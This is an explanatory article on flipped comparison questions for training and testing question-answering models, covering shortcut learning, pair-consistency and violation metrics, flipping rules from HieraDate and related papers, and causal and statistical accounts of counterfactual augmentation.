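# Training question-answering models on minimally altered questions whose answers change

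## What is a flipped question, and what fault in question-answering models is it meant to catch?

A flipped question differs from an ordinary question by a word or phrase that makes the opposite answer correct. Question-answering models read a text and answer questions about it. Researchers test these models on flipped questions to see whether a model takes account of the word that decides the answer. They also add flipped questions to training data, so that a model cannot do well while ignoring that word.

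Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) give a simple example in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?* A model receives two short encyclopedia passages. One says George Washington was born on February 22, 1732, and the other gives Lawrence Washington's dates as 1718 to 1752. The question is "Who was born first, George Washington or Lawrence Washington?", and the correct answer is Lawrence. If "first" becomes "later", the correct answer is George, although nothing else in the question or the passages changes. The original question and its changed version, each with its own correct answer, form a pair. Flipped questions belong to a wider class of questions with small changes that change their answers.

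Ho and colleagues included flipped questions in HieraDate, their dataset of questions about dates, to make sure models do not exploit superficial features of a question. They also tried the dataset as extra training data.

### The task and three benchmarks

In reading comprehension, a system answers questions about a given text. The answer is often a span, which is a run of words copied from the text. A multi-hop question requires facts from two or more passages, and a comparison question asks which of two named things has more or less of some property, or which came earlier or later. The Washington question is both, since it compares two men and neither man's article answers it alone.

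Three benchmarks matter most for flipped questions. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions from crowd workers, who read Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions that needed facts from more than one of them. For the comparison questions, the workers saw two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things and asked, for example, which of two basketball players had played for more teams.

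In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset by filling question templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. The dataset has 192,606 questions, of which 57,989 are comparison questions.

For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write 96,567 questions that require counting, sorting, arithmetic or similar operations over a single Wikipedia passage. They accepted only questions that an existing model could not answer. Because each question draws on one passage, DROP's comparison questions, such as "Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona?", are not multi-hop, but they depend on the same small words.

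### Shortcuts, and why ordinary tests miss them

A model can answer many benchmark questions by relying on shortcuts. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines these as statistical correlations in the data that let a model perform well without acquiring all the intended knowledge.

Word overlap is the most familiar case. The survey gives an example from SQuAD, an older benchmark of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs. The question is what helps to determine whether a geological fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault, and one sentence of the paragraph contains nearly the same words next to the answer, "the key bed". A model can match the words and copy the phrase beside them without knowing what a fault is.

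A model can also guess the answer from the type of question. If a question begins with "when" and the passage contains only one date, that date is probably the answer. Models can learn to rely on the answer's position too. In an experiment described in the survey, models trained only on SQuAD questions whose answers lay in the first sentence of the passage did much worse on the ordinary development set.

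Comparison questions have their own shortcuts. Yang and colleagues noticed that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the article on Iron Maiden alone. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that DROP's questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the paragraph. A model could do well on them by tracking where each event appears in the paragraph, without using any dates.

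The usual test set does not expose any of this. Dataset builders normally split one pool of questions at random into training and test sets, so both contain the question writers' habits. Gardner and colleagues call the result "systematic gaps", and cite a dataset of sentence pairs in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other, in either the training or the test set. A model that learns to treat "cat" as a sign of contradiction gets credit for it on the test.

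The same thing can happen with dates. Suppose nine in ten of a dataset's birth-date questions say "first" and one in ten says "later". A model that always returns the person with the earlier date will score 90%. It is hard to tell this model from one that reads the word correctly and makes occasional mistakes elsewhere, and a larger test set from the same source would not help.

Such a dataset still contains some questions that defeat the shortcut, and a model could in principle learn the intended skill from those. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built two synthetic datasets to study why this often doesn't happen. They started from SQuAD and gave every entry an easy version that could be answered with a shortcut and a hard version that required the model to recognize a paraphrase. They produced the paraphrases by machine-translating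 English text into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

In one dataset of 7,072 entries, the easy version came from deleting sentences. A hard passage might name two singers, Beyoncé and Lisa, so a "who" question has two possible answers. Without the sentence about Lisa, the question word alone is enough to find the answer. In the other dataset of 8,514 entries, the easy passage contained both the paraphrase and the original sentence, which shared many words with the question.

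Models learned the easy versions faster. BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, reached 90% on the easy training questions from the first dataset after 250 steps, but needed 350 steps on the hard ones. These were separate runs, so they measure how hard each version is to learn and don't directly show which one a model learns first from a mixed dataset. Mixing in easy questions did lower scores on hard ones for BiDAF, an older reading model. It scored 69% on hard test questions after training only on hard questions, but 55% when easy questions made up 90% of its training data.

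Lai and colleagues checked a sample of the datasets by hand and found that answering the hard version required the paraphrase in only 30 of 36 answerable cases. Their experiment did not test words like "first" and "later", so it supports the case for flipped questions only by analogy. Still, "return the earlier date" looks like a simpler rule than "return the earlier or later date, depending on a word", and training does little to push a model past the simpler rule if that rule nearly always works.

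### What a pair measures that a single question does not

Flipping the question exposes this fault. A model that ignores "first" and "later" treats the two Washington questions as the same question and gives the same name twice. The correct answer is Lawrence for "born first" and George for "born later", so a model that picks either man both times gets exactly one question right, whether it picked him by his date, his place in the question or the length of his article.

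How bad this looks depends on the score. Most papers report two standard ones. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, after minor clean-up such as dropping "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the model's answer has *m* words, the reference has *n*, and they share *s*, then precision is *s/m*, recall is *s/n*, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*s* / (*m* + *n*)

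The F1 reported for a dataset is the average over its questions. Dua and colleagues made the measure stricter for DROP, where an answer with the wrong number scores zero even if its other words match the reference answer.

F1 can give partial credit to a wrong answer. If a model answers "George Washington" when the correct answer is "Lawrence Washington", one of the two words matches, so the answer scores 0.5 on F1 and 0 on exact match (EM). A model that ignores the deciding word still gets the other question in the pair right, so it averages 0.75 on F1 and 0.5 on EM. Neither average makes it obvious that the model ignored that word.

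Pair consistency, the share of pairs in which a model answers both questions correctly, is zero for this model. A model that guessed between the two names independently each time would also average 0.5 on EM, but would get both questions right in a quarter of the pairs.

The violation rate measures something slightly different, namely how often a model contradicts itself. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, state the rule for flips as follows, where *q* is a question, *p* a passage, *a* the model's answer, and the subscript marks the flipped question and the opposite answer:

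(*q*, *p*, *a*) → (*q*<sub>sym</sub>, *p*, *a*<sub>sym</sub>)

A model that gives one answer to a question should give the opposite answer to its flip. The violation rate is the percentage of examples on which the model's answers break this rule or a similar one. It does not depend on whether the answers are correct. If a model answers that George was born first and Lawrence was born later, when the reverse is true, both answers are wrong but they are consistent with each other. A low violation rate is therefore a good result only if the model also scores high on correctness.

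Asai and Hajishirzi found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had an F1 of 75.5 on HotpotQA comparison questions but a violation rate of 65.2%. Guessing between two names would produce a violation rate of about 50%. In one of their examples, RoBERTa named the same film director, B. Reeves Eason, as having both more and less professional scope than a colleague.

### From inverted questions to contrast sets

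A year earlier, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this kind in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*. They automatically inverted 665 comparison questions from HotpotQA, for instance changing "Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?" to ask who was born later. They did not change the models. Along with the usual F1, they reported a joint F1, which takes the lower of the two scores for each pair of original and inverted questions, making it a graded form of pair consistency.

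BERT scored 54.65 on the original questions, 32.49 on the inverted ones and 19.27 jointly. The team's own system, DecompRC, scored 67.80, 65.78 and 55.80. DecompRC splits a comparison question into simpler ones ("Emma Bull was born when?"), answers them separately, and then applies an explicit operation such as "which is smaller" to the answers. It chooses the operation partly by looking for words from a fixed list, such as "later" and "earlier". BERT's poor results are more informative because much of DecompRC's robustness is built in by hand.

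In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used altered texts to train models as well as test them, though they worked with film reviews and sentence pairs instead of questions. They asked crowd workers to revise each review to reverse its verdict, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads text in both directions, trained on about 1,700 original reviews, classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of revised ones, not far above chance.

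Adding the revised reviews to the network's training data raised its accuracy on revised reviews to 92.0%. More data alone does not explain this, because the same network reached only 59.6% when trained on an equal number of reviews that were all original. The problem was much milder in BERT, which scored 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on revised ones when trained only on originals.

Gardner and colleagues turned the idea into a general recommendation for test sets. A contrast set is a group of test examples made by changing one example slightly, typically in ways that alter its correct answer. The researchers want experts, preferably the people who built the dataset, to write the changes by hand without consulting a model's output, so that the set does not merely collect one model's weaknesses. For most of the ten datasets they tried, an edit took one to three minutes.

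For DROP they made 947 new examples in 623 sets. Some edits were flips as defined here, such as changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier". Others added a reasoning step, or changed the dates of events or their order in the question or passage. The table gives the results for DROP, four other reading datasets and the film-review collection that Kaushik and colleagues used. Each row is for a model that was at or near the best of its time. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model got every example right, including the original.

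| Dataset | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref, tracking who is who (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation (EM) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time (EM) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| IMDb, film reviews (accuracy) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |

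When Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, they lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points on the edited examples, far less than the models did on Quoref and ROPES. This suggests that the models' losses on those two datasets are not fully explained by the edited examples being harder. DROP was not among the four, and some of its edits deliberately added reasoning steps, so the 25.7-point fall on DROP cannot be attributed to flipped words alone. Gardner and colleagues also point out that although contrast sets can reveal failures, a good score does not prove that a model has understood the task, since no set covers every possible change.

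Contrast sets were deliberately kept out of the training data for fear that a model trained on them might learn new simple rules, which would make the test as misleading as the one it replaced. Anyone who trains on flipped questions has to take that risk seriously, particularly when the test questions are made with the same list of word changes as the training questions.

### Flips and paraphrases

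A flip differs from a paraphrase, which researchers also use to test and train models. In their survey, Ho and colleagues separate edits that preserve the correct answer from edits that change it. "Which Washington has the earlier birth date, George or Lawrence?" is a paraphrase of the original question because much of the wording is different but the answer is still Lawrence. A model fails on a paraphrase when the new wording leads it to change its answer, and fails on a flip when it keeps its old answer even though the correct one has changed. The model that always returns the earlier date would pass the paraphrase test.

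Asai and Hajishirzi compared paraphrases and flips as additions to a training set. On WIQA, a dataset of cause-and-effect questions, paraphrases barely changed RoBERTa's accuracy (74.9% to 75.2%) and left its violation rate at about 12%. Flips and other questions derived by logical rules raised accuracy to 76.3% and halved the violation rate to 6.0%. They conclude that paraphrasing gave no notable improvement, but on QuaRel, a much smaller dataset of qualitative comparisons, paraphrases cut the violation rate from 19.2% to 14.5%, and flips cut it only slightly more, to 13.5%.

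## How is a question flipped, and how is the new answer known?

Researchers usually flip questions with a short program. The programs use different word lists but follow the same basic procedure:

1. Find a comparison question, for instance by searching for "born first".
2. Identify the two candidates, meaning the two things that the question compares.
3. Replace the word or phrase that sets the direction of the comparison with its opposite.
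4. Make the candidate that was not the original answer the new answer.
5. Discard the question if the candidates tie, or if there are not exactly two of them.

*Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (Dua, Dasigi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from HotpotQA: "Is the Marsilea or the Brabejum the genus of more individual species of plants?" The answer is Marsilea, a group of water ferns with about 65 species, because Brabejum, an evergreen tree, has only one. A program changes "more" to "less" in the question and switches the answer to Brabejum.

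The program flips the question and labels it using only the question and the original answer, without reading the passage. This takes very little computation, but errors in the original answers carry over. If the dataset had wrongly given Brabejum as the original answer, the program would have labelled the flipped question "Marsilea", and both answers in the pair would be wrong.

### HieraDate's ten phrases

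HieraDate has the narrowest rules. Ho and colleagues searched the comparison questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA for phrases about dates of birth and death. Ten phrases covered every question they collected, and they gave each phrase a fixed replacement.

| Phrase in the original question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| born first, born earlier | born later |
| born later | born first |
| died first, died earlier | died later |
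| died later, died second, died last | died first |
| died more recently | died first |
| lived longer | lived shorter |

Every phrase the program replaces includes a verb, so it changes "first" only where the word describes a birth or a death. Replacing "first" with "last" everywhere would turn "Which band released its first album later?" into a question about the bands' last albums, and the original answer would not determine the new one.

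The last row produces awkward English, since most people would ask who "died younger" or "had the shorter life", not who "lived shorter". The meaning is still clear and the new answer is correct, but no rule in the table starts from "lived shorter", so the phrase probably appears only in flipped questions. It is not rare there, because Ho and colleagues raised the share of lifespan questions from 11.3% to 22.1% of the examples by looking up missing dates and turning some birth-date questions into lifespan questions.

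Most of HieraDate comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose answers are easy to trace. To make a comparison question for that dataset, a program by Ho and colleagues randomly picked two things of the same kind, such as two people, and found a property that Wikidata records for both. The program used the property only if both values also appeared in the matching Wikipedia articles, and then worked out the answer from the two values. HotpotQA has no such records, so the HieraDate team extracted the names with software and annotated the dates by hand for the 114 HotpotQA questions they used.

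Some Wikidata dates did not match the text exactly, so the team corrected them by hand. The code repository, Alab-NII's *HieraDate*, lists examples of these corrections. In one case they changed "2010" to "25 December 2010".

### An antonym dictionary and the word "not"

To make rules that would work on many subjects, Asai and Hajishirzi collected the 500 most frequent verbs, the 500 most frequent adjectives and 50 verb phrases from the training data of WIQA and QuaRel. Annotators picked out the ones that have a direction, such as "increase" and "earlier", and wrote an opposite for each. The dictionary has 64 pairs, including more/less, younger/older, heat up/cool down and lose weight/gain weight. Asai and Hajishirzi also used it for HotpotQA, although they had not drawn any of the words from that dataset.

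Many comparison questions contain no word of this kind. "El Nuevo Cojo and Golf Magazine, which one is owned by Time Inc?" asks which magazine has a property, not which has more of it. For these questions, the program looks for a pattern such as "which one is" and adds or removes "not". Adding "not" to this question changes the answer from Golf Magazine to El Nuevo Cojo.

HotpotQA does not list the possible answers to a question, so the program looks for them by searching the question for the titles of the supplied passages. If it finds two titles, and both passages contain evidence for the answer, it treats those titles as the possible answers.

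WIQA needs a different rule because it has three possible answers: "more", "less" and "no effect". The program can reverse a question's cause, its effect or both. For the question "If the person has his ears more protected, will less sound be detected?", the correct answer is "more", meaning that the effect becomes more likely. If the program changes "more protected" to "less protected", the answer becomes "less". If it also changes "less sound" to "more sound", the two reversals cancel out and the answer returns to "more".

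When the original answer is "no effect", Asai and Hajishirzi leave it unchanged. This is reasonable when the cause is unrelated to the effect, but it can give a wrong answer in other cases. For example, extra water may have no effect on a plant that already has plenty, while less water could kill it.

### Negated verbs, swapped names and existing pairs

Dua and colleagues call a set of closely related questions and answers an instance bundle. They use three rules to make bundles from HotpotQA. Each rule needs two possible answers from the question, which a program finds using simple text patterns.

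One rule replaces comparison words with their opposites, as in the Marsilea question. Another negates the main verb, turning "played" into "didn't play", and uses software to put the verb into the right form. The second rule covers questions that Asai and Hajishirzi's "is not" pattern would miss.

The remaining rule keeps every word and swaps the two things being compared. "Are rock A's wavelengths shorter or longer than rock B's?" becomes "Are rock B's wavelengths shorter or longer than rock A's?" The answer changes because the choice is between "shorter" and "longer", not between the two rocks. The same swap would not change the answer to "Who was born first, George Washington or Lawrence Washington?", which is Lawrence in either order. A program therefore has to identify what kind of answer a question calls for before it swaps anything.

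Some datasets already contain suitable pairs. ROPES has 14,322 questions written by crowd workers, whom Lin, Tafjord and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations*, encouraged to write pairs of questions in which a very small change leads to a different answer. One passage explains that flowers developed bright petals to attract the animals that pollinate them, and the accompanying situation describes two categories of flower, one pollinated by wind and the other by animals. A worker asked which category would be more likely to have brightly colored petals, and then which would be less likely.

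Dua and colleagues find such pairs by measuring how many words two questions share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the questions, the Jaccard index is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

They group questions with a similarity index of at least 0.8 and require every question in a group to have a different answer, because a light paraphrase with the same answer can also score above 0.8.

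The two questions about petals have 13 distinct words each and share 12 of them. Together they contain 14 distinct words, so the index is 12/14, or 0.86. In another ROPES pair, one question asks whether category B would have more or less efficient fertilization than category A, and the other swaps A and B. Those questions contain exactly the same words, so their index is 1.

If two questions each have *n* distinct words and differ in one, the index is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which reaches 0.8 only when *n* is at least 9. The Washington question has 8 distinct words, so it would score 7/9, or 0.78, against its flipped version, and the search would miss the pair. The 0.8 threshold works better on ROPES, where training questions average 10.9 words.

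The advantage of question mining is that a person wrote each answer, so the program doesn't have to predict it. But mining produces no new questions and works only where people have already written pairs. Dua and colleagues found very few pairs in HotpotQA, so they generated them there.

### When "the other one" is the wrong answer

When the candidates are two names, these generation rules all assume that there are no other candidates and that exactly one of the two is correct for each version of the question.

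When a question compares two people's birth dates, changing "Who was born first?" to "Who was born later?" changes the answer from the person with the earlier date to the person with the later one. If the dates differ, these are different people, so the answer to one question determines the answer to the other.

If the two were born on the same day, neither question has a correct answer. Ho and colleagues removed comparisons between equal values when they built 2WikiMultiHopQA, which they could do because they had the values. A program that sees only the question and the original answer can't check for ties, so it relies on the question's writer to have excluded them.

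Incomplete dates are harder to handle. Wikidata uses a zero for an unknown month or day, and Ho and colleagues replaced each zero with a 1, so "1718" became January 1, 1718. This is harmless for the Washingtons, who were born 14 years apart. But suppose one person lived from 1700 to 1750, with no months or days recorded, and another from June 1, 1700 to March 1, 1750. With the default dates, the first person lived 50 years and the second 49 years and nine months. The first person could actually have been born on the last day of 1700 and died on the first day of 1750, at 49. We can't tell from these dates who lived longer, so the answers to both versions of the question are guesses.

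Switching the answer to the other candidate also fails when there are three candidates. Suppose a question asks which of three people, born in 1718, 1732 and 1740, was born first. If the program changes "first" to "last", the correct answer is the person born in 1740, but "the other candidate" could mean either of two people. If it changes "first" to "later", the question is unclear, because two of the three were born later than the first. HieraDate replaces "died second" with "died first", which similarly makes sense only for two people. A program that has all the dates could sort them and pick the right answer, but one that only switches names has to skip such questions.

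Questions about a property raise a different problem, since both candidates may have the property, or neither. The possibilities for candidates A and B are as follows.

| Who has the property | Correct answer to the original | Correct answer after adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | A | B |
| Only B | B | A |
| Both | Both | Neither |
| Neither | Neither | Both |

If the original question has exactly one correct answer, its negation does too. The last two rows matter only when the original was faulty, for example because the question writer did not notice that both magazines were American.

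This holds only if "not" applies to the whole property. Suppose the question is which of two writers, A or B, was American and won a Nobel Prize. Both were American, but only A won the prize, so the answer is A. If the program adds "not" after "was", the new question is which writer was not American and won a Nobel Prize. Neither writer fits, but the program still gives B as the answer.

Negation can also depend on what a passage leaves out. In the example about Time Inc., the passage describes El Nuevo Cojo as an American Spanish-language magazine and doesn't mention an owner. The new answer is correct only if a reader may assume that a company not named as the owner is not the owner.

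Ho and colleagues found a similar gap in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Wikipedia describes Ebenezer Adam as a Ghanaian educationist and politician, but Wikidata lists only "politician". A program relying on Wikidata would wrongly conclude that Adam was not an educationist. They had to check the occupation questions by hand, but dates were fairly consistent between the two sources, so dates are relatively safe to start with.

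### Coverage, cost and checking

The safest rules apply to the fewest questions. Ho and colleagues found only 878 suitable date questions in HotpotQA's training set, about 5% of its 17,456 comparison questions. Their phrases also don't cover most of the things that 2WikiMultiHopQA compares by date, including films, albums, songs and buildings.

Asai and Hajishirzi added 3,538 flipped questions to about 90,000 HotpotQA originals, an increase of roughly 4%. The increase is small because most HotpotQA questions are not comparisons and have nothing to flip. The 3,538 were a random 90% of the questions their program produced, so it must have produced about 3,900, equal to 22% of the number of comparison questions. They added far more to WIQA, 24,715 examples to about 30,000 originals, because nearly every question there includes a change the program can reverse.

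Dua and colleagues paired about 93% of the comparison questions in their development set. Their broader rules probably explain the difference, especially the rule for negating verbs, which lets the program flip questions that have no word like "more".

Yes/no questions can increase coverage further. Min and colleagues sorted comparison questions into ten kinds and found that a program could invert seven of them, including some with yes/no answers. If the answer to "Did the Battle of Stones River occur before the Battle of Saipan?" is yes, changing "before" to "after" makes it no. Swapping "same" and "different" is even safer, because two things must be one or the other. The three kinds they left out were questions about whether both things have a property, whether either does, and what the two have in common, the last of which has no natural opposite.

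| Method | Human work | Reach | Main risk to the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: ten phrases | Phrase list, some dates annotated or corrected by hand | About 5% of HotpotQA training comparisons | Incomplete dates |
| Asai and Hajishirzi: antonyms and "not" | Annotators write 64 antonym pairs | About 22% of the same questions | Negation |
| Dua and colleagues: three rewriting rules | Word lists and text patterns | About 93% of a set of HotpotQA comparisons | Negation, swaps in the wrong kind of question |
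| Dua and colleagues: question mining | None, if question writers already worked in pairs | Many ROPES questions, very few in HotpotQA | Errors in the original answers |

These methods all cost much less than paying people to write new questions. Researchers can alter other kinds of question by editing the reasoning steps or asking a language model to write the altered version, but then they can't get the new answer just by switching two names.

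Ho and colleagues did the most to check their results. They took 100 random samples from HieraDate's test set and had two graduate students answer the questions in each, using the passages. The students averaged 95.5% exact match on the flipped questions and 94.0% on the originals, so phrases like "lived shorter" do not seem to have confused them. The upper bound, which presumably counts a question as correct if either student got it right, was 100% for both types of question. Ho and colleagues examined the mistakes and attributed them to carelessness.

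This is good evidence that most of the answers are right. But even if none of the 100 samples had a wrong answer, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, or around 260 of the 8,745 flipped training questions.

The students also received each sample's questions as a list, so they probably saw the original and its flip together. Someone who has answered "Who was born first?" can answer "Who was born later?" by giving the other name, which is the rule the check was meant to test. Lin and colleagues avoided this when measuring human performance on ROPES by choosing 400 questions with no passage or situation in common, so their experts could not use one question in a pair to answer the other.

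Neither Asai and Hajishirzi nor Dua and colleagues report a similar check of their flipped HotpotQA questions, even though rules that add "not" can go wrong in more ways than rules about dates.

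## Why should training on both versions remove a shortcut, and which shortcuts survive?

As in the Washington example, a rule that ignores the changed phrase gets exactly one question in each pair right, so it scores 50% over all the pairs, however well it did on the original questions.

Suppose every question in a dataset asks which of two people was born first, and the first-named person is the correct answer 80% of the time. Always picking the first-named person would score 80% on the original questions. It would score only 20% on the flipped questions, because the correct answer to each is now the other person, so its score over both sets would be 50%.

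Training normally minimizes cross-entropy, which penalizes a model by −ln *p* when it gives the correct answer a probability of *p*. The unit is the nat. Suppose a model knows only the order of the names, and always gives the first-named person a probability of *q*. Its average penalty on the originals is

*L*(*q*) = −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.8, where it equals 0.50 nats. A model that guessed evenly would have a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so training rewards the model for learning the order of the names. With the flipped questions added, both coefficients become 0.5. The lowest penalty is then 0.69 nats, at *q* = 0.5, so using the order of the names no longer reduces the penalty.

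The same is true of "pick the earlier date", "pick the longer article" and every other rule that ignores the changed word. Researchers don't need to know which of these rules a model has learned, or even that the rule exists.

The cancellation is complete only if every question has a flip. Asai and Hajishirzi added only about one flip for every five comparison questions in HotpotQA's training set. If a shortcut gave the right answer to 80% of the original comparison questions, and the flips came from a random sample of them, it would still be right on about 70% of the combined set. The lowest cross-entropy achievable with it would rise only to 0.61 nats.

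An even split may not be enough in practice either. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share that a shortcut could not solve. When the shortcut was to look for the answer in the first sentence, BERT did equally well on answers inside and outside that sentence only if 70% of the training answers lay outside it. For two shortcuts in RACE, a multiple-choice dataset, the shares were 80% and 90%. For word matching and guessing from the type of question, almost no share closed the gap between questions the shortcut could solve and those it could not.

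This is probably partly because those questions have more than two possible answers. In a five-sentence passage, a rule that always picks the first sentence would be right 20% of the time by chance, so it still does better than chance when half the dataset's answers are in that sentence. A comparison question has two candidates, so chance is 50%.

### The shortcut that survives

Now suppose the model learns a slightly longer rule: pick the first-named person if the question says "first", and the second-named person if it says "later". This rule is right on 80% of the originals in the invented dataset. Whenever it is right on an original, it is also right on the flip, because both the rule's answer and the correct answer switch to the other person.

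| Rule | Originals | Flips | Pair consistency | Violation rate | Lowest cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first-named person | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0.69 |
| First-named for "first", second-named for "later" | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0.50 |
| The same rule, after swapping the names in a random half of the pairs | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |

A model using the longer rule never gives contradictory answers and uses the deciding word, but it ignores the dates. Flipping every question in the dataset leaves the rule as accurate as before.

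Switching "first" and "later" in a question changes the answer but not the order of the names, so a model could still use that order to answer. Randomly swapping the names removes this shortcut because it changes their order without changing the answer. If a program swaps the names in half of the pairs, the first-named person is correct for half of the "first" questions and half of the "later" ones.

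Language models rely on the order of names. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models that compared things using their own knowledge of the numbers, and order was the dominant shortcut for all of them. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger thing was in the position it favored. In a similar test, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) asked OLMo-2 32B each question in both orders at several stages of its training. At stages when position strongly predicted the model's choices, reversing the order changed its answer for most pairs.

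Other shortcuts survive both flipping and swapping. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* also found a weaker but consistent tendency to treat the more famous of two things as the larger. Neither change affects a shortcut that picks the more famous thing when the question asks for the larger and the less famous when it asks for the smaller. To remove it, researchers would have to choose pairs in which the more famous thing is the larger one only half the time.

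Questions in DROP about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph, so a model can pick the event mentioned earlier for "first" and the other for "later". Breaking this rule requires editing the passage, as Gardner and colleagues did for some of their contrast sets.

### The causal account

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) returned to the rewritten film reviews in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* to ask why training on them helps. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews had treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive, although both only name a genre. Workers who reversed a review's verdict kept its genre, so each "horror" review had a counterpart with the same word and the opposite verdict. A classifier trained on both versions gave the word little weight.

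Their explanation uses a small linear model. A hidden background factor *z* affects two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but only *x*₁ affects the label *y*:

*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁

*x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂

*y* = *ax*₁ + *u*<sub>*y*</sub>

The *u* terms are random variation. If a linear regression measures *x*₁ exactly, it gives *x*₂ no weight. If it measures *x*₁ with some error, *x*₂ becomes useful as a second clue to *x*₁. For example, set *a*, *b*, *c* and all the variances to 1, and let *s* be the variance of the measurement error. The weights are then

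*x*₁: 3 / (3 + 2*s*)

*x*₂: *s* / (3 + 2*s*)

With no error they are 1 and 0, at *s* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at *s* = 3 they are equal. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network that represents a text imperfectly is much like a regression with a badly measured *x*₁. This seems to fit comparison questions, since the order of two names is much easier to pick up than the order of two dates.

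An edit changes *x*₁ but not *x*₂, so *x*₂ no longer gives any information about *x*₁ or the label. The regression then gives *x*₂ no weight, even if its measurement of *x*₁ is still poor.

The model also helps explain why the shortcut survives. The answer to the Washington question has two causes, the deciding word and the order of the birth dates, and a flip changes only the word. If question writers tend to name the older person first, the order of the names remains a clue to the order of the dates unless the names are swapped too.

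To test their account, Kaushik and colleagues replaced parts of the training reviews with random words. They expected accuracy to fall more when they replaced the words that people had edited, especially on reviews from other sources. Replacing all the edited words lowered a simple classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp business reviews. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp.

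BERT fit the prediction less well. It lost 31.4 points on Yelp without the edited words, but also 13.6 points without the other words. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and accept that real text is much messier than their model.

### The statistical account

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion without a causal model. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should predict the answer. "Amazing" appears mostly in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it might say the film was far from amazing. For a label *y* with two values, they require *p*(*y* | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) = 0.5 for every feature *x*<sub>*i*</sub>.

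People who write datasets break this requirement through habit. Gardner and colleagues represent the habit as a writer who draws examples from an unbiased pool and, with probability *r*, rejects any that combine the feature with the less expected label. Among the remaining examples that have the feature, the share with the expected label is

1 / (2 − *r*)

The invented dataset's 80% corresponds to *r* = 0.75, so writers reject three in four questions whose first-named person is the wrong answer. Collecting more questions the same way makes the bias easier to detect but leaves the share at 80%.

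Models pick up these correlations even when they are slight. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a relative of BERT, after it had been trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Among the words assigned to each label, they compared the 50 most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. ALBERT gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the strongly associated words.

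They also worked out what editing does. Suppose an edit leaves the feature in place and changes the label with probability *s*. Among the edited examples that have the feature, the share with the expected label is

(1 − *rs*) / (2 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.75, this share is 20% if every edit changes the label and 50% if half do. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise changing the label about half the time. That is good advice for edited examples used alone, but not for pairs. When a training set combines the originals with an equal number of edits, changing every label brings the overall share to 50%, while changing half leaves it at 65%.

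The formula assumes that whether an edit changes the label doesn't depend on which features it changes. Gardner and colleagues say that people editing real text can't meet this condition. A flipping program doesn't meet it either, because it changes the answer by changing one kind of word.

A test of single features would also miss the shortcut that survives flipping, because that shortcut combines two features. In the invented dataset with its flips, the first-named person is correct half the time. A person named in a question that says "first" is also correct half the time, because each question names two people and one of them is always correct. But the first-named person in a "first" question is correct 80% of the time.

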